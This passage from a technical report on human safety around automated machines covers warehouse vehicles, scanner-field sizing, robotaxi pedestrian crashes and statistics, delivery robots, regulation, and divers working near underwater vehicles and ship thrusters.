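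Automatic restart is the other common failure. Once a person has stepped through a light curtain, its beams are clear again, so the robot could restart with the person still inside. Ding and colleagues therefore made every stop *latch*, meaning the robot stays stopped until an operator has cleared the cause and acknowledged it at a control panel.

A manual reset is not enough by itself. In the December 2024 death described earlier, a co-worker reset the machine from the control panel without knowing that someone was inside. The operator should be able to see the whole danger zone from the reset button, and sensors should cover any part that is out of sight. Anyone who enters the zone to work still needs lockout.

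Automatic restart can be acceptable in an SSM cell only if the sensors cover every place a person could be and would detect someone standing still, crouching or lying down. Lockout is harder with a humanoid because its legs stay powered to keep it balanced while it stands. The technician has to sit it down or support it from a frame before locking out the power and going near it.

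## Mobile robots in warehouses

A monitor in a fixed cell covers one area of floor, but a warehouse robot's danger zone moves with it past racks, loading docks and people doing other jobs. The robot's safety therefore depends on the building as well as the vehicle.

### Three ways to share the floor

In a *goods-to-person* system, low robots lift whole shelves and carry them to workers at fixed stations. Amazon's Kiva robots are the best-known example, according to Kowalski's *Unfulfilled* (2025), a study of a US retailer's warehouses. The robots drive in a closed area, and the main protections are the fence and controlled entry. If someone has to go in to pick up a fallen box, the robots in that part of the floor must stop and stay stopped until everyone is out. The weak point is the count of people inside, which may be wrong if a second person follows the first through the gate.

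In mixed aisles, driverless forklifts and carts share the floor with people on foot. Their safety depends on the vehicle detecting people and braking in time, and on enough clearance that it cannot crush anyone against a rack.

In the third arrangement, a motorised cart meets a picker at the shelf or follows her as she works. She stands within arm's reach of it many times an hour, so distance cannot be the main protection. The cart has to approach slowly and stay still while she loads it. Keyence's *Safety Laser Scanners* describes scanners that also prevent a vehicle from starting when someone is close.

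### What the standards require

ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, from robot forklifts to small carts. The 2020 edition lists 27 safety functions, according to TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021). Person detection, brake control and the emergency stop all need performance level (PL) d, according to Pilz's *Safety on Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021). Overspeed detection needs PL c and load handling needs PL b, though Pilz warns that the risk assessment may often require a higher level for load handling.

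The older European standard required only that the detector send a stop signal. ISO 3691-4 requires the truck to stop before it or its load touches a stationary person, so a test has to include the brakes. The ANSI standard also requires the brakes to come on automatically if the truck loses power or control of its speed or steering.

The permitted speed depends on the clearance and on whether the person detection is working. These are three common cases from the two guides to the 2020 edition:

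| Clearance | Person detection | Highest speed | Type of zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 500 mm on both sides and ahead | Active | Rated speed | Operating zone |
| More than 500 mm on both sides and ahead | Muted | 0.3 m/s | Operating hazard zone, with markings or warnings |
| 100 to 500 mm on the wall side | Active | 1.2 m/s | Operating hazard zone, with warnings |

The 2023 edition revised the annex that contains these limits, so designers should check them against the current text.

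A vehicle 0.8 m wide needs an aisle at least 1.8 m wide to run at its rated speed. If a person takes up 0.5 m at one side of a 2.1 m aisle and the vehicle passes 0.5 m from them, it has only 0.3 m left on the wall side and must slow to 1.2 m/s. The software that steers around the person usually has no safety rating, so Pilz advises verifying that the speed and the scanner field really change.

ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), the current edition of the standard, also defines two enclosed zones, a *restricted zone* meant to keep out unauthorised people and a *confined zone* meant to keep out everyone. Trucks may go faster in a restricted zone, but Pilz notes that this requires a detailed hazard analysis and additional measures.

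Part 1 of the American R15.08 series is for the robot's manufacturer, and Part 2 covers integrating a robot or fleet at a site. Part 3, which the robot industry association A3 (2026) published in April, covers the user's duties, including managing changes to the robots' work and surroundings. ANSI notes that Part 1 is mainly for workplaces where people have been trained to deal with the robots. A delivery driver entering from the dock may not have had this training and so needs a barrier or an escort.

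ISO 3691-4 includes requirements for preparing the site and putting the trucks into service. Pilz lists hazards that the truck's maker may not have addressed, such as objects the scanner cannot detect, floors that lengthen braking distance, blind corners and trucks that stop in front of emergency exits. The employer remains responsible for a safe workplace, so it should watch the loaded truck stop for a test object on the worst stretch of the site's floor.

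### Sizing the scanner field

A vehicle's scanner field must be long enough for the vehicle to stop before it reaches a person at the field's edge. SICK's *Operating instructions microScan3 Safety laser scanner* (2016) gives a formula for the field length that adds several supplements to the stopping distance. In an illustrative example, a 500 kg vehicle carrying a 500 kg load at 1.5 m/s on a dry floor slows at 1.25 m/s².

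| Part of the field | Calculation | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner's response | 1.5 m/s × 0.08 s | 120 mm |
| Vehicle controller's response | 1.5 m/s × 0.12 s | 180 mm |
| Braking | 1.5² ÷ (2 × 1.25) | 900 mm |
| Measurement error | fixed | 65 mm |
| Feet in front of the detected leg | vehicle close to the floor | 150 mm |
| Brake wear | 10% of braking distance | 90 mm |
| **Field length** | | **1,505 mm** |

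The field must also extend past each side of the vehicle by the measurement error plus the foot allowance. A vehicle 800 mm wide therefore needs a field 1,230 mm wide.

DGUV's *Using laser scanners* (2015) reports that users often ignored the scanner maker's instructions on the supplements. Leaving out all three here would shorten the field by a fifth.

Changes in load, floor and speed matter more:

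| Conditions | Braking distance | Field length |
|---|---|---|
| Full load, dry floor, 1.5 m/s | 0.90 m | 1.51 m |
| No load | 0.45 m | 1.01 m |
| Full load, wet floor that halves the deceleration | 1.80 m | 2.50 m |
| Full load, dry floor, 1.2 m/s | 0.58 m | 1.09 m |
| Full load, dry floor, 1.5 m/s, reflector within 6 m of the field | 0.90 m | 1.86 m |

A technician who measures the vehicle's braking without a load will set the protective field half a metre too short. If the vehicle keeps its dry-floor field on the wet floor, it will hit a stationary person at almost 0.9 m/s. The site can lengthen the field to 2.50 m or limit the vehicle's speed on the wet floor to 1.1 m/s.

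SICK's formula includes only the vehicle's movement, on the assumption that the person notices the danger and stands still. The separation rule for robot arms does not rely on that assumption. Someone walking towards this vehicle at 1.6 m/s would collide with it while it was still moving at about 1.1 m/s. To allow for their walking, the protective field would have to be about 3.7 m long.

If a picker steps out of an aisle half a metre in front of the vehicle, it will hit her at about 1.3 m/s, however long its detection field is. TÜV Rheinland reports that the 2020 edition of ISO 3691-4 excluded people who approach the truck or step sideways into its path. The scope of the 2023 edition does not list this exclusion, but the vehicle still needs the same distance to stop. It therefore has to pass the ends of aisles at less than 0.9 m/s, or a barrier has to make people come out further ahead of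 it.

ISO defines a truck's speed as that of its fastest-moving point, including the load. If a vehicle 1.2 m long turns around a point 1.5 m to its side and its centre moves at 1.0 m/s, its outer front corner moves at 1.33 m/s. To keep that corner within a limit of 1.2 m/s, the centre must move no faster than 0.9 m/s. If the vehicle spins on the spot, its corners swing out 0.32 m beyond its sides, but the straight-ahead field extends only 0.22 m beyond them. That field also still points down the old aisle as the vehicle turns into a new one. The controller therefore has to switch to a field shaped for the turn before the turn begins.

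When a truck travels forks first, the scanner's detection field has to start at the fork tips or the front of the load. If the forks reach 1.2 m beyond the scanner, a 1.5 m field has to extend 2.7 m from it, and a pallet may block the scanner's view. To pick up a pallet, the truck has to drive towards an obstacle, so its controller may mute the detection. The 0.3 m/s limit applies while detection is muted, to give a person time to move away if there is room.

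A floor-level sensor field does not protect people from descending forks. *Fatality Narrative* describes the death of a 45-year-old dock coordinator at a water bottling company in December 2015. A driverless forklift had stopped, with its forks raised, because of an obstacle. According to FACE, a US programme that investigates deaths at work, he was probably bending or kneeling under the forks, outside the sensor field, to reach a piece of plastic. When he removed it, the system reset and the forks came down on him. Signs on the truck warned people not to stand there. A truck that has stopped with its forks raised should need a deliberate restart by someone who can see under the forks.

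If the load sticks out 0.3 m at the front and 0.2 m on each side, the scanner's field grows to 1.81 m by 1.63 m. SICK recommends a scanning height of about 150 mm, and no more than 200 mm, so that the scanner detects people lying down. At that height, it usually doesn't detect the overhang or the upper body of someone leaning into the aisle. Unless the vehicle can reliably identify its load, the field should be sized for the largest permitted load.

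### The map change of May 2019

On 24 May 2019, a worker was labelling pallets beside an automated guided vehicle. The vehicle's software had excluded the area where she stood, but someone had changed it to mark the area as "free". The vehicle set down a pallet of tile there, pinning her between two pallets. A co-worker tried the emergency stop at the back of the vehicle, but it failed. She was taken to hospital with a dislocated and fractured hip. The Machine Record's *Employee Dislocates And Fractures Hip When Pinned By AGV* repeats this account from OSHA.

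The account does not cover why the vehicle failed to detect her, who changed the software or what was wrong with the emergency stop. Detection may have been muted for the drop-off. The old exclusion had protected her whether or not the sensors worked, and the software change removed it while she was still working there.

Marking an area "free" on the map has the same effect as taking down a fence, though it can look like a storage decision to the person at the keyboard. Only a few named people should be able to make this change, and someone responsible for safety should approve it after walking the area and asking who works there. The controller should record each change, and the old map should stay in force until the tests are complete.

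| Change | What to retest before release |
|---|---|
| Opening a closed area | Tasks people do there, clearances, detection at every drop-off point, markings, every emergency stop |
| Raising a speed limit | Stopping distance with the heaviest load, field length, stability |
| Introducing a new load or pallet | Overhang, field width, braking, stability |
| Moving a rack or wall | Clearances, blind corners, escape routes |
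| Updating the traffic software | Field switching, muting, restart after a stop |

Affected workers also need to hear about the change before the first vehicle arrives. Emergency stops need regular tests even when nothing has changed, because a fault may otherwise stay hidden until someone needs the button.

When a technician repairs a guided vehicle on the warehouse floor, switching it off does not stop the others, so the technician also has to temporarily close that area to traffic on the vehicles' map. In June 2021, a worker was repairing one vehicle when a second drove up and broke his leg with its forks, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Is Struck By AGV And Sustains Broken Leg*.

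### Fewer severe injuries, more strain

Warehouse robots can contribute to injuries without touching anyone. In *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025) found 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones at robotic warehouses than at conventional ones. An earlier version of the paper used data from more than 140 Amazon warehouses in the United States between 2016 and 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*.

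Severe injuries, such as broken bones and bad falls, kept people off work. Non-severe injuries were mostly sprains, strains and repetitive-motion problems that often put people on lighter duties (George Mason University, *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer*, 2025). Non-severe injuries increased most sharply in busy periods such as Prime Day and the winter holidays.

The two percentages have different baselines, so subtracting one from the other does not give the change in total injuries. The total rises if a conventional warehouse has more than about half as many non-severe injuries as severe ones. Whether an injury counts as severe also depends partly on the employer. If robotic sites are quicker to offer light duties, a strained back that would count as severe elsewhere may count as non-severe there.

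Burtch and colleagues attribute at least part of the increase to a faster pace of work. They also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon workers, in which people at robotic sites described the work as less exhausting, but some reported targets two to three times higher. Carrier Management (2020), citing an investigation by the news organisation Reveal, gives targets of about 100 items an hour at traditional sites and up to 400 at robotic ones.

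Amazon maintains that robots make its warehouses safer. It reports that in 2022 its robotic sites had lower rates of both recordable injuries and injuries that led to lost working time. In Fortune (2023), a spokesperson said that injury rates in its buildings "have improved significantly" and were slightly above average in some areas and slightly below in others.

A union coalition reached the opposite conclusion for 2019. According to OnLabor's *Amazon’s Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers*, it counted 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at robotic sites, over 54% more than at the others. Different definitions of a serious injury may explain part of the disagreement. If the coalition included injuries that led to light duties, Burtch and colleagues would class many of them as non-severe. Neither the coalition's comparison nor Amazon's rules out other explanations,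 such as differences in the sites' size or what they ship. The study by Burtch and colleagues is the best evidence of the three, but it too reports only an association.

None of these figures measures how often robots hit people. Severe injuries probably fell mainly because robots took over the heavy lifting and long walks, so a supplier cannot use the decline as evidence that a vehicle detects people reliably.

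Goods-to-person stations best prevent collisions, but they may also be the hardest arrangement on workers' bodies. Kowalski surveyed 1,506 workers at 16 warehouses of one retailer. Those at goods-to-person stations, where they could move only a few feet, reported higher physical demands than those who worked with mobile carts. The survey recorded workers' own ratings rather than injuries, but the results fit the pattern of fewer heavy jobs and more repetitive ones.

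Preventing strain injuries requires lower pick-rate targets, job rotation and better-designed stations rather than better scanners, and these measures need their own rows in the hazard list. In its investigation of Amazon's warehouses, the US Senate HELP Committee found no evidence that the company had adopted certain injury-reduction proposals from Project Soteria, an internal study. The site should track strains separately from contacts and near misses with vehicles, and compare both with the pick rate. Pace may also affect collisions, since pickers trying to meet a target have less time to look before stepping out.

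### Humanoids on the warehouse floor

In November 2026 the warehouse operator GXO Logistics and the robot maker Apptronik agreed to expand their trials of Apollo, Apptronik's humanoid robot. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the new trials will begin in working warehouses in 2027 and will test Apollo on picking, packing, sorting and moving boxes. The first deployment is due in North America in late 2027. The companies intend to deploy up to 1,000 robots worldwide over four years if the robots meet agreed targets for safety, performance and operations.

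The standard for balancing robots will probably not be finished until several months after late 2027, so much of the safety evidence will have to come from the trials. The rules for trucks are only a partial guide, because their half-metre clearance does not allow for a falling humanoid, and their scanner formula requires a fixed braking distance, which a walking robot does not have.

GXO and Apptronik also plan to show that Apollo can work alongside GXO's staff. A trial behind barriers would provide little evidence of this, and success at packing would not show that Apollo can pick in a shared aisle. For each task, the companies should therefore report how many hours people spent within reach of the robot, how often it stopped for them or fell, and what pick rate those people had to maintain.

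## Automated vehicles and pavement robots among pedestrians

Warehouse operators can train their pickers, mark the aisles and keep visitors out, but pedestrians on a city street have had no training, have not agreed to the risk and may be young children. Automated vehicles are also much faster than warehouse machines, and they cannot keep a full stopping distance from everyone on the kerb because people stand and walk within a metre or two of their path all day.

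### Stopping distances at two urban speeds

In this example, a child steps out 10 m ahead of an automated car. The car takes half a second to detect the child and apply its brakes, then slows at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road.

| | 30 km/h | 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance before braking starts | 4.17 m | 6.94 m |
| Braking distance | 4.96 m | 13.78 m |
| **Total stopping distance** | **9.13 m** | **20.72 m** |
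| Speed on reaching the child | Stops 0.87 m short | 44 km/h |
| Same, on a wet road (4.5 m/s²) | 15 km/h | 46 km/h |
| Same, dry road, human driver who needs 1.5 s | 30 km/h | 50 km/h |

The car's quick reaction saves the child at 30 km/h but hardly helps at 50 km/h, so safety depends mostly on how fast the car was going before anyone appeared. On these figures, a car should go no faster than 32 km/h on a dry road and 27 km/h on a wet one if a child might appear 10 m ahead.

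People on the kerb are a harder problem because they can enter the car's path before it can stop. A child who stands 1.5 m from the path and runs at 3 m/s reaches it in half a second, just as the brakes take hold. If the car is travelling at 50 km/h and the child sets off 7 to 21 m ahead of it, the car cannot stop in time. Under the separation rule for robot arms, the car would have to slow down for every such person, and on a busy street it would rarely get above a crawl. Developers instead assume that most people on the kerb will stay there, and need rules for when that assumption is reasonable.

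### Formal rules for driving distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed such rules in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They called the model *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS). Its best-known formula gives the smallest safe gap behind another vehicle:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / 2b_min − v_f² / 2b_max

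The rear car travels at v_r and the front car at v_f. During its response time, ρ, the rear car may still be accelerating at a rate a. It then brakes at b_min or harder, while the front car brakes no harder than b_max.

If both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking rates of 4 and 8 m/s², the gap must be at least 22.9 m. A person standing in the road has no braking distance, so the last term is zero and the gap rises to 34.9 m. This is longer than the 20.7 m in the table mainly because the rule is based on only moderate braking.

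Other RSS rules cover cutting in, right of way and places with limited visibility. A car must also avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another, even if someone else would be to blame.

IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, lists the assumptions a developer's safety model must include about other road users in common situations, such as their highest speed and how sharply they may speed up or turn. The standard does not prescribe RSS or any other formula, and the developer or the regulator sets the values.

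Those values largely determine the result for pedestrians. Suppose a car passes a parked van that could hide a child. The next table gives the highest speed from which the car can stop before the child reaches its path, assuming the same half-second reaction time and dry-road braking as before.

| Gap between van and car's path | Child walks at 1.6 m/s | Child runs at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 3 km/h | 0 |
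| 2 m | 19 km/h | 4 km/h |
| 3 m | 35 km/h | 13 km/h |

Passing a parked van a metre further out helps a great deal if a child walks out from behind it. If she runs, the car must creep past every parked van to avoid some risk of hitting her. A developer who assumes that children walk gets a usable car, but the safety proof does not cover a child who runs. The safety case should state the assumed speed of the child and justify it with measurements from the places where the car will drive, including streets near schools.

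RSS has other gaps that better parameter values would not close. Its formulas take the position and speed of each road user as given, so they do not protect someone whose position or speed the software has misjudged. Responsibility is also a poor guide to protecting children, because a five-year-old who runs into the road may count as the cause of the crash. And rules about keeping a safe distance do not determine what the car should do after it has hit someone.

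### Tempe, 2018: the hazard that was missing from the design

In the Uber crash in Tempe, described at the start, the software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian. According to the NTSB's accident report, with each change the software discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as stationary, or as travelling along the next lane.

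The car was travelling at about 43 mph when the software determined, only 1.2 seconds before impact, that a collision was imminent. The software then held back braking for one second. Uber had added this delay, called *action suppression*, because false alarms could cause needless hard braking. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while its own system was driving. By calculation, full braking at 7 m/s² from the moment the software detected the danger, with 0.2 seconds for the brakes to take hold, would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 24 mph.

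A safety case must define the operating context and list its hazards. The Tempe crash shows that a safety case for Uber's vehicle would have failed on this point, because the design made no allowance for jaywalking. The crash also undermines Uber's reliance on the operator as a safeguard. To justify that reliance, Uber would have needed evidence that an operator who had watched an uneventful drive for hours would still look up and brake within a second.

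### San Francisco, 2023: the wrong safe state

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco, and the impact threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked hard, struck her and stopped. It then pulled towards the kerb with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m).

According to Cruise's recall report to NHTSA, the software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. The planned response to that type of crash was to move out of traffic. The recall covered 950 vehicles and changed the software so that the car would stay where it was after a similar crash.

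This case contradicts the claim about the safe state. Pulling over makes sense after another car has scraped a door, but it is dangerous when someone may be under the vehicle, and the robotaxi could not reliably rule that out. A sounder design would keep the car still after any contact that might involve a person, until someone has checked that nobody is underneath.

The aftermath also exposed a weakness in the evidence regulators receive. Cruise's first crash reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and nobody can test a safety case against records that omit how the person was hurt. In 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for the omission.

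### Santa Monica, 2026: a child near a school

At about 8:30 on the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and was empty, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press's *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) lists other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. Police said she was outside the crosswalk and away from the guard, Axios reported in *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026).

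Waymo said the car was travelling at about 17 mph when the child crossed in front of it, according to Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*. *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (McGraw Hill, 2026) gives the impact speed as under 6 mph. The child fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. The car stopped almost at once and stayed in its lane. The NTSB reports that a remote assistant called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb. This was much closer to the right response after a collision than the Cruise car's.

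Waymo said that the car had performed exactly as planned, but that does not show that the plan was right. The car's speed of 17 mph was legal because the limit had risen from 15 to 25 mph about 40 feet (12 m) before the crash site. If the car had been travelling at 15 mph, and the girl had appeared at the same distance, it would have stopped before reaching her with the same reaction time and braking. Braking distance depends on the square of the speed, so slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes a distance proportional to 17² − 6², or 253, while stopping from 15 mph takes one proportional to 15², or 225.

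A human driver might have done much worse at the same speed. The reaction and braking figures used above imply that the girl came into view roughly 7.4 m ahead. At 17 mph, a driver who needed one second to react would have hit her before braking.

Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* explains that the verdict on an automated taxi's driving depends on the driver chosen for comparison. In one case, a child ran out near a school, and the taxi braked sooner than an average driver would have. But a prudent professional would already have been going slower because of the school, the hour and the double-parked vehicles. The professional standard suits a commercial taxi service better.

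NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 28 January, covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles. The agency is examining whether the car drove cautiously enough for a school at drop-off time, how the system is meant to behave in and around school zones, and how it responded after the impact. The NTSB issued preliminary findings on 3 March. It is still investigating all aspects of the crash and has not yet determined a probable cause.

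### Waymo's record with pedestrians

One collision cannot show whether the cars are safer than human drivers overall. Waymo's published data for that comparison cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta.

Over that distance, Waymo's cars were in 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, 93% fewer than the 93 expected of human drivers under Waymo's benchmark. Waymo's rate was one such crash per 39 million miles, compared with one per 2.9 million for human drivers.

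Waymo marks the difference as statistically significant but gives no confidence interval for it. The standard 95% interval for a count of 7 is 2.8 to 14.4, so if the benchmark is exact, the reduction is between about 84% and 97%.

The benchmark comes from police crash records and traffic counts for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo weights it towards the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the benchmark to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to police. That percentage is a national estimate and may be wrong for pedestrians in these cities. Without the adjustment, the benchmark falls from 93 crashes to about 63, and the reduction becomes 89%, with an interval of 77% to 96%.

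Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, objects that the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars without the latest safety features. The criticism is fair, since a new taxi service should do better than a drunk driver in an old car. But only an extreme correction would close the gap between Waymo and the human benchmark. If we removed the benchmark's adjustment for unreported crashes, then halved what remained to exclude the worst drivers and cars, about 32 crashes would be left. Even the top of Waymo's interval, 14.4, is less than half of that.

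Another common objection is that many robotaxis are empty, so fewer people are inside to be hurt. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared federal reports of automated-vehicle crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers. A smaller share of the automated-vehicle crashes injured anyone, and empty cars accounted for about 42% of that difference. The objection matters for injury crashes in general but has little bearing on the pedestrian figures, because pedestrians are outside the car.

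Mileage is also an imperfect measure of how often a car meets pedestrians. Waymo adjusts for location but not for time of day, and a car passes fewer pedestrians per mile at 3 a.m. than at noon. Waymo's cities also have little snow, and Quartz (2026) reports that analysts point to another limitation, that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The results are therefore weak evidence of how safe the cars would be in a new city with harsh winters.

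*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a US research body funded by insurers, provides some independent support. It covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. After removing duplicates and incidents that a person would not normally have reported to the police, IIHS found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in all crashes ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for humans. IIHS gives no separate result for pedestrians.

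*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) is still right about deaths. Koopman estimates that it takes about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that a fleet matches a human rate of one per 100 million. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has driven too few miles for a meaningful comparison. Since pedestrians make up roughly one in six US road deaths, the same test for pedestrian deaths alone would take nearly two billion miles without a pedestrian death. There is strong evidence, however, that Waymo's cars do better than the average driver on pedestrian injuries in the cities where they operate.

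### Delivery robots on the pavement

A 40 kg delivery robot moving at 1.5 m/s has 45 joules of kinetic energy, compared with about 69,000 for a two-tonne car at 30 km/h. The robot is unlikely to kill anyone, though it could knock over a frail person. A 2020 Pennsylvania law permits heavier robots, up to 550 pounds (249 kg) unloaded, to travel at up to 12 mph in pedestrian areas. An unloaded robot at those limits has about 3,600 joules, 80 times as much as the 40 kg robot.

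A small robot more often endangers people by standing still than by moving. A robot 0.6 m wide leaves only 0.9 m on a pavement 1.5 m wide, barely enough for a wheelchair. If it stops on a kerb ramp, a wheelchair user crossing the road may be unable to get out of the traffic. Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user in Pittsburgh, described being caught this way in 2019, when a delivery robot blocked the ramp as the lights changed. The University of Pittsburgh then paused the robots' trial. The safe state for such a robot must therefore specify where it stops as well as its speed. The robot should wait to cross where it leaves the ramp free, and be able to clear a ramp even after most faults.

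Blind people may trip over a low, quiet machine. A white cane reaches about a metre ahead. If a person walking at 1.3 m/s and a robot moving at 1.5 m/s approach each other head-on, the cane touches the robot only about a third of a second before they collide. The robot should therefore stop well before the cane reaches it, make a sound and keep to one side. An operator's records should include blocked ramps and forced detours as well as collisions, because a robot may force a wheelchair user into the road without touching them.

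### How the rules require safety to be shown

In the United States, no federal agency approves driving software before a robotaxi goes into service. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and some states require permits. A company can write a safety case under the standard UL 4600, but no federal rule requires one.

The main federal source of evidence is NHTSA's Standing General Order, which since 2021 has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. A 2025 amendment exempted many minor incidents. Waymo filed its formal report on the Santa Monica collision within five days. But companies do not have to report the miles they drive, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot calculate a crash rate for any other operator. IIHS wants NHTSA to require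 companies to report mileage, while legislation in Congress has stalled.

The crash reports need careful handling because, as Jang found, companies record driverless operation differently. A search of the 2021 to 2024 reports for crashes with no driver or operator of any kind returns 455 from Waymo and one from all other companies combined, because Cruise recorded its driverless cars as having a remote operator. Companies also write the accounts of their own crashes, and in 237 of 512 crashes where the form listed a police agency, the written account left out the police and made the crash look too minor to report.

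Under United Nations rules, a manufacturer needs approval before sale. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping on roads that are closed to pedestrians, but it still requires the car to avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h (1.4 m/s). The requirement does not cover a child who runs out from behind an SUV, because the child is hidden and moving faster than 5 km/h.

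A broader UN regulation on automated driving systems was due for a vote in June 2026. The draft would require manufacturers to submit a safety case, pass an audit of how they manage safety, complete track and road tests, and report on performance in service. UN regulations bind only the countries that apply them, so manufacturers should check which rules apply in each market. The European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles suggest a target of no more than one death per ten million hours of operation. At an average speed of 30 km/h, that is one death per 300 million km.

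HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2023), which the British government commissioned, proposes a more detailed scheme for low-speed automated vehicles. The manufacturer would submit a safety case for the vehicle and the operator would submit another for the deployment. Much of the testing would take place on the actual route. If a collision was unavoidable, assessors would ask whether the vehicle reduced the harm as well as a human driver probably would have.

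The scheme would also treat a failure to detect a pedestrian during testing as a near miss, even if the pedestrian never stepped into the vehicle's path. Such failures are probably far more common than collisions, so they can reveal a weakness in the software before anyone is hurt. The US reporting order covers only crashes, so a company does not have to tell NHTSA about a detection failure that did not lead to one.

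## Divers near underwater vehicles and ship thrusters

A diver may not see a machine until it is a few metres away, and may have nowhere to go. Protection under water therefore depends mostly on planning the job so that diver and machine cannot come into contact.

### Why divers are so exposed

Divers often see very little. During the fatal accident in Scapa Flow described below, horizontal visibility was at most 10 m, and about 6 m at the depth of the wreck. A vehicle approaching at 1 m/s would reach a diver six seconds after coming into view at 6 m. Divers also swim slowly, especially when towing an umbilical or working against a current.

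Divers cannot safely escape a hazard by surfacing quickly. Gas dissolves in a diver's body at depth and has to come out gradually, so divers pause on the way up. The Herald describes these decompression stops as periods at a constant, fairly shallow depth that prevent "the bends". Rapid ascents can also cause gas embolisms (bubbles that block blood vessels) and pressure injuries (Kutzke and Sattar, 2026, *Towards Physical Underwater Robotic Assistance for Scuba Diver Movement in Confined Spaces*). A diver may therefore have to stay 3 m below the surface for several minutes, within reach of passing propellers.

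Warnings may not reach divers either. A commercial diver's umbilical carries a voice line as well as gas, but noise from a ship close overhead can interfere with the voice line, and if the umbilical is cut, the diver loses both. Recreational divers carry their own gas, but the boat crews at Scapa Flow had no way to speak to them underwater.

### What a piloted vehicle can do to a diver

A remotely operated vehicle (ROV) is an underwater robot that a pilot steers through a cable. ROVs weigh from a few kilograms to many tonnes. IMCA's *Remotely Operated Vehicle Intervention During Diving Operations* (2020) lists twelve key hazards to divers working very close to an ROV. The table groups these hazards with some of the document's precautions.

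| Hazard | Precaution |
|---|---|
| Umbilicals snag each other or trap the diver | Divers avoid crossing the ROV's tether |
| ROV strikes, traps or crushes the diver | Diver stays 4 m from an active work ROV and moves clear before it moves |
| Thruster or mechanical arm injures the diver | Guards on every thruster |
| Failed insulation gives an electric shock | Crew monitors the insulation and ends joint work if readings become unacceptable |
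| ROV blocks the way to the diving bell or tangles with it | ROV stays out from between divers and bell, and never goes under a moving bell |
| Silt, bright lights or noise affect the diver's sight or hearing | Pilot reports at once if poor visibility makes the ROV's position uncertain |
| ROV damages a structure, cable or pipe near the diver | Pilot locates hazards and plans each move |
| Diver uses the ROV for transport | Prohibited |

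If the ROV loses power, a one-knot current (about 0.5 m/s) could carry it across the 4 m clearance in only eight seconds. IMCA therefore prefers to keep an observing ROV down-current of the divers, so that the current carries it away from them if it fails.

An ROV's tether can wrap around a diver's umbilical while the vehicle is stationary. When the pilot later moves the ROV away, the tether may drag a diver who is well outside the 4 m. Distance from the vehicle is therefore not enough, and crews have to keep track of the tether and the umbilical as well.

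The safe state depends on what is entangled. If the diver or the diver's umbilical is caught on the ROV, IMCA advises against switching off the power, because the water current could sweep an uncontrolled ROV into the diver. The pilot should hold the ROV still, with the thrusters isolated if conditions allow. But if only the ROV's cable is caught, the crew should cut the electrical supply before a diver goes to free it. The two instructions are easy to confuse in an emergency, so the team should rehearse both.

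When divers and ROVs work together, the diving supervisor has authority over the ROV pilot. The supervisor watches the same video as the pilot and decides when the ROV may enter the water, leave its underwater garage and come back. Work stops if communications fail. One person has to coordinate movements because a movement that looks harmless on the pilot's screen may tighten a tether around a diver who is out of view.

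### An umbilical too short to reach the thruster

The thrusters of a ship on dynamic positioning (DP) may start or speed up at any moment to correct its position. IMCA's *Diving Operations from Vessels Operating in Dynamically Positioned Mode* (2008) requires the crew to restrain the working diver's umbilical so that it cannot come within 5 m of a thruster, propeller or water intake. The standby diver, who is there to rescue the working diver, needs an umbilical with 2 m more reach to manoeuvre, but it must still stay at least 3 m from these hazards.

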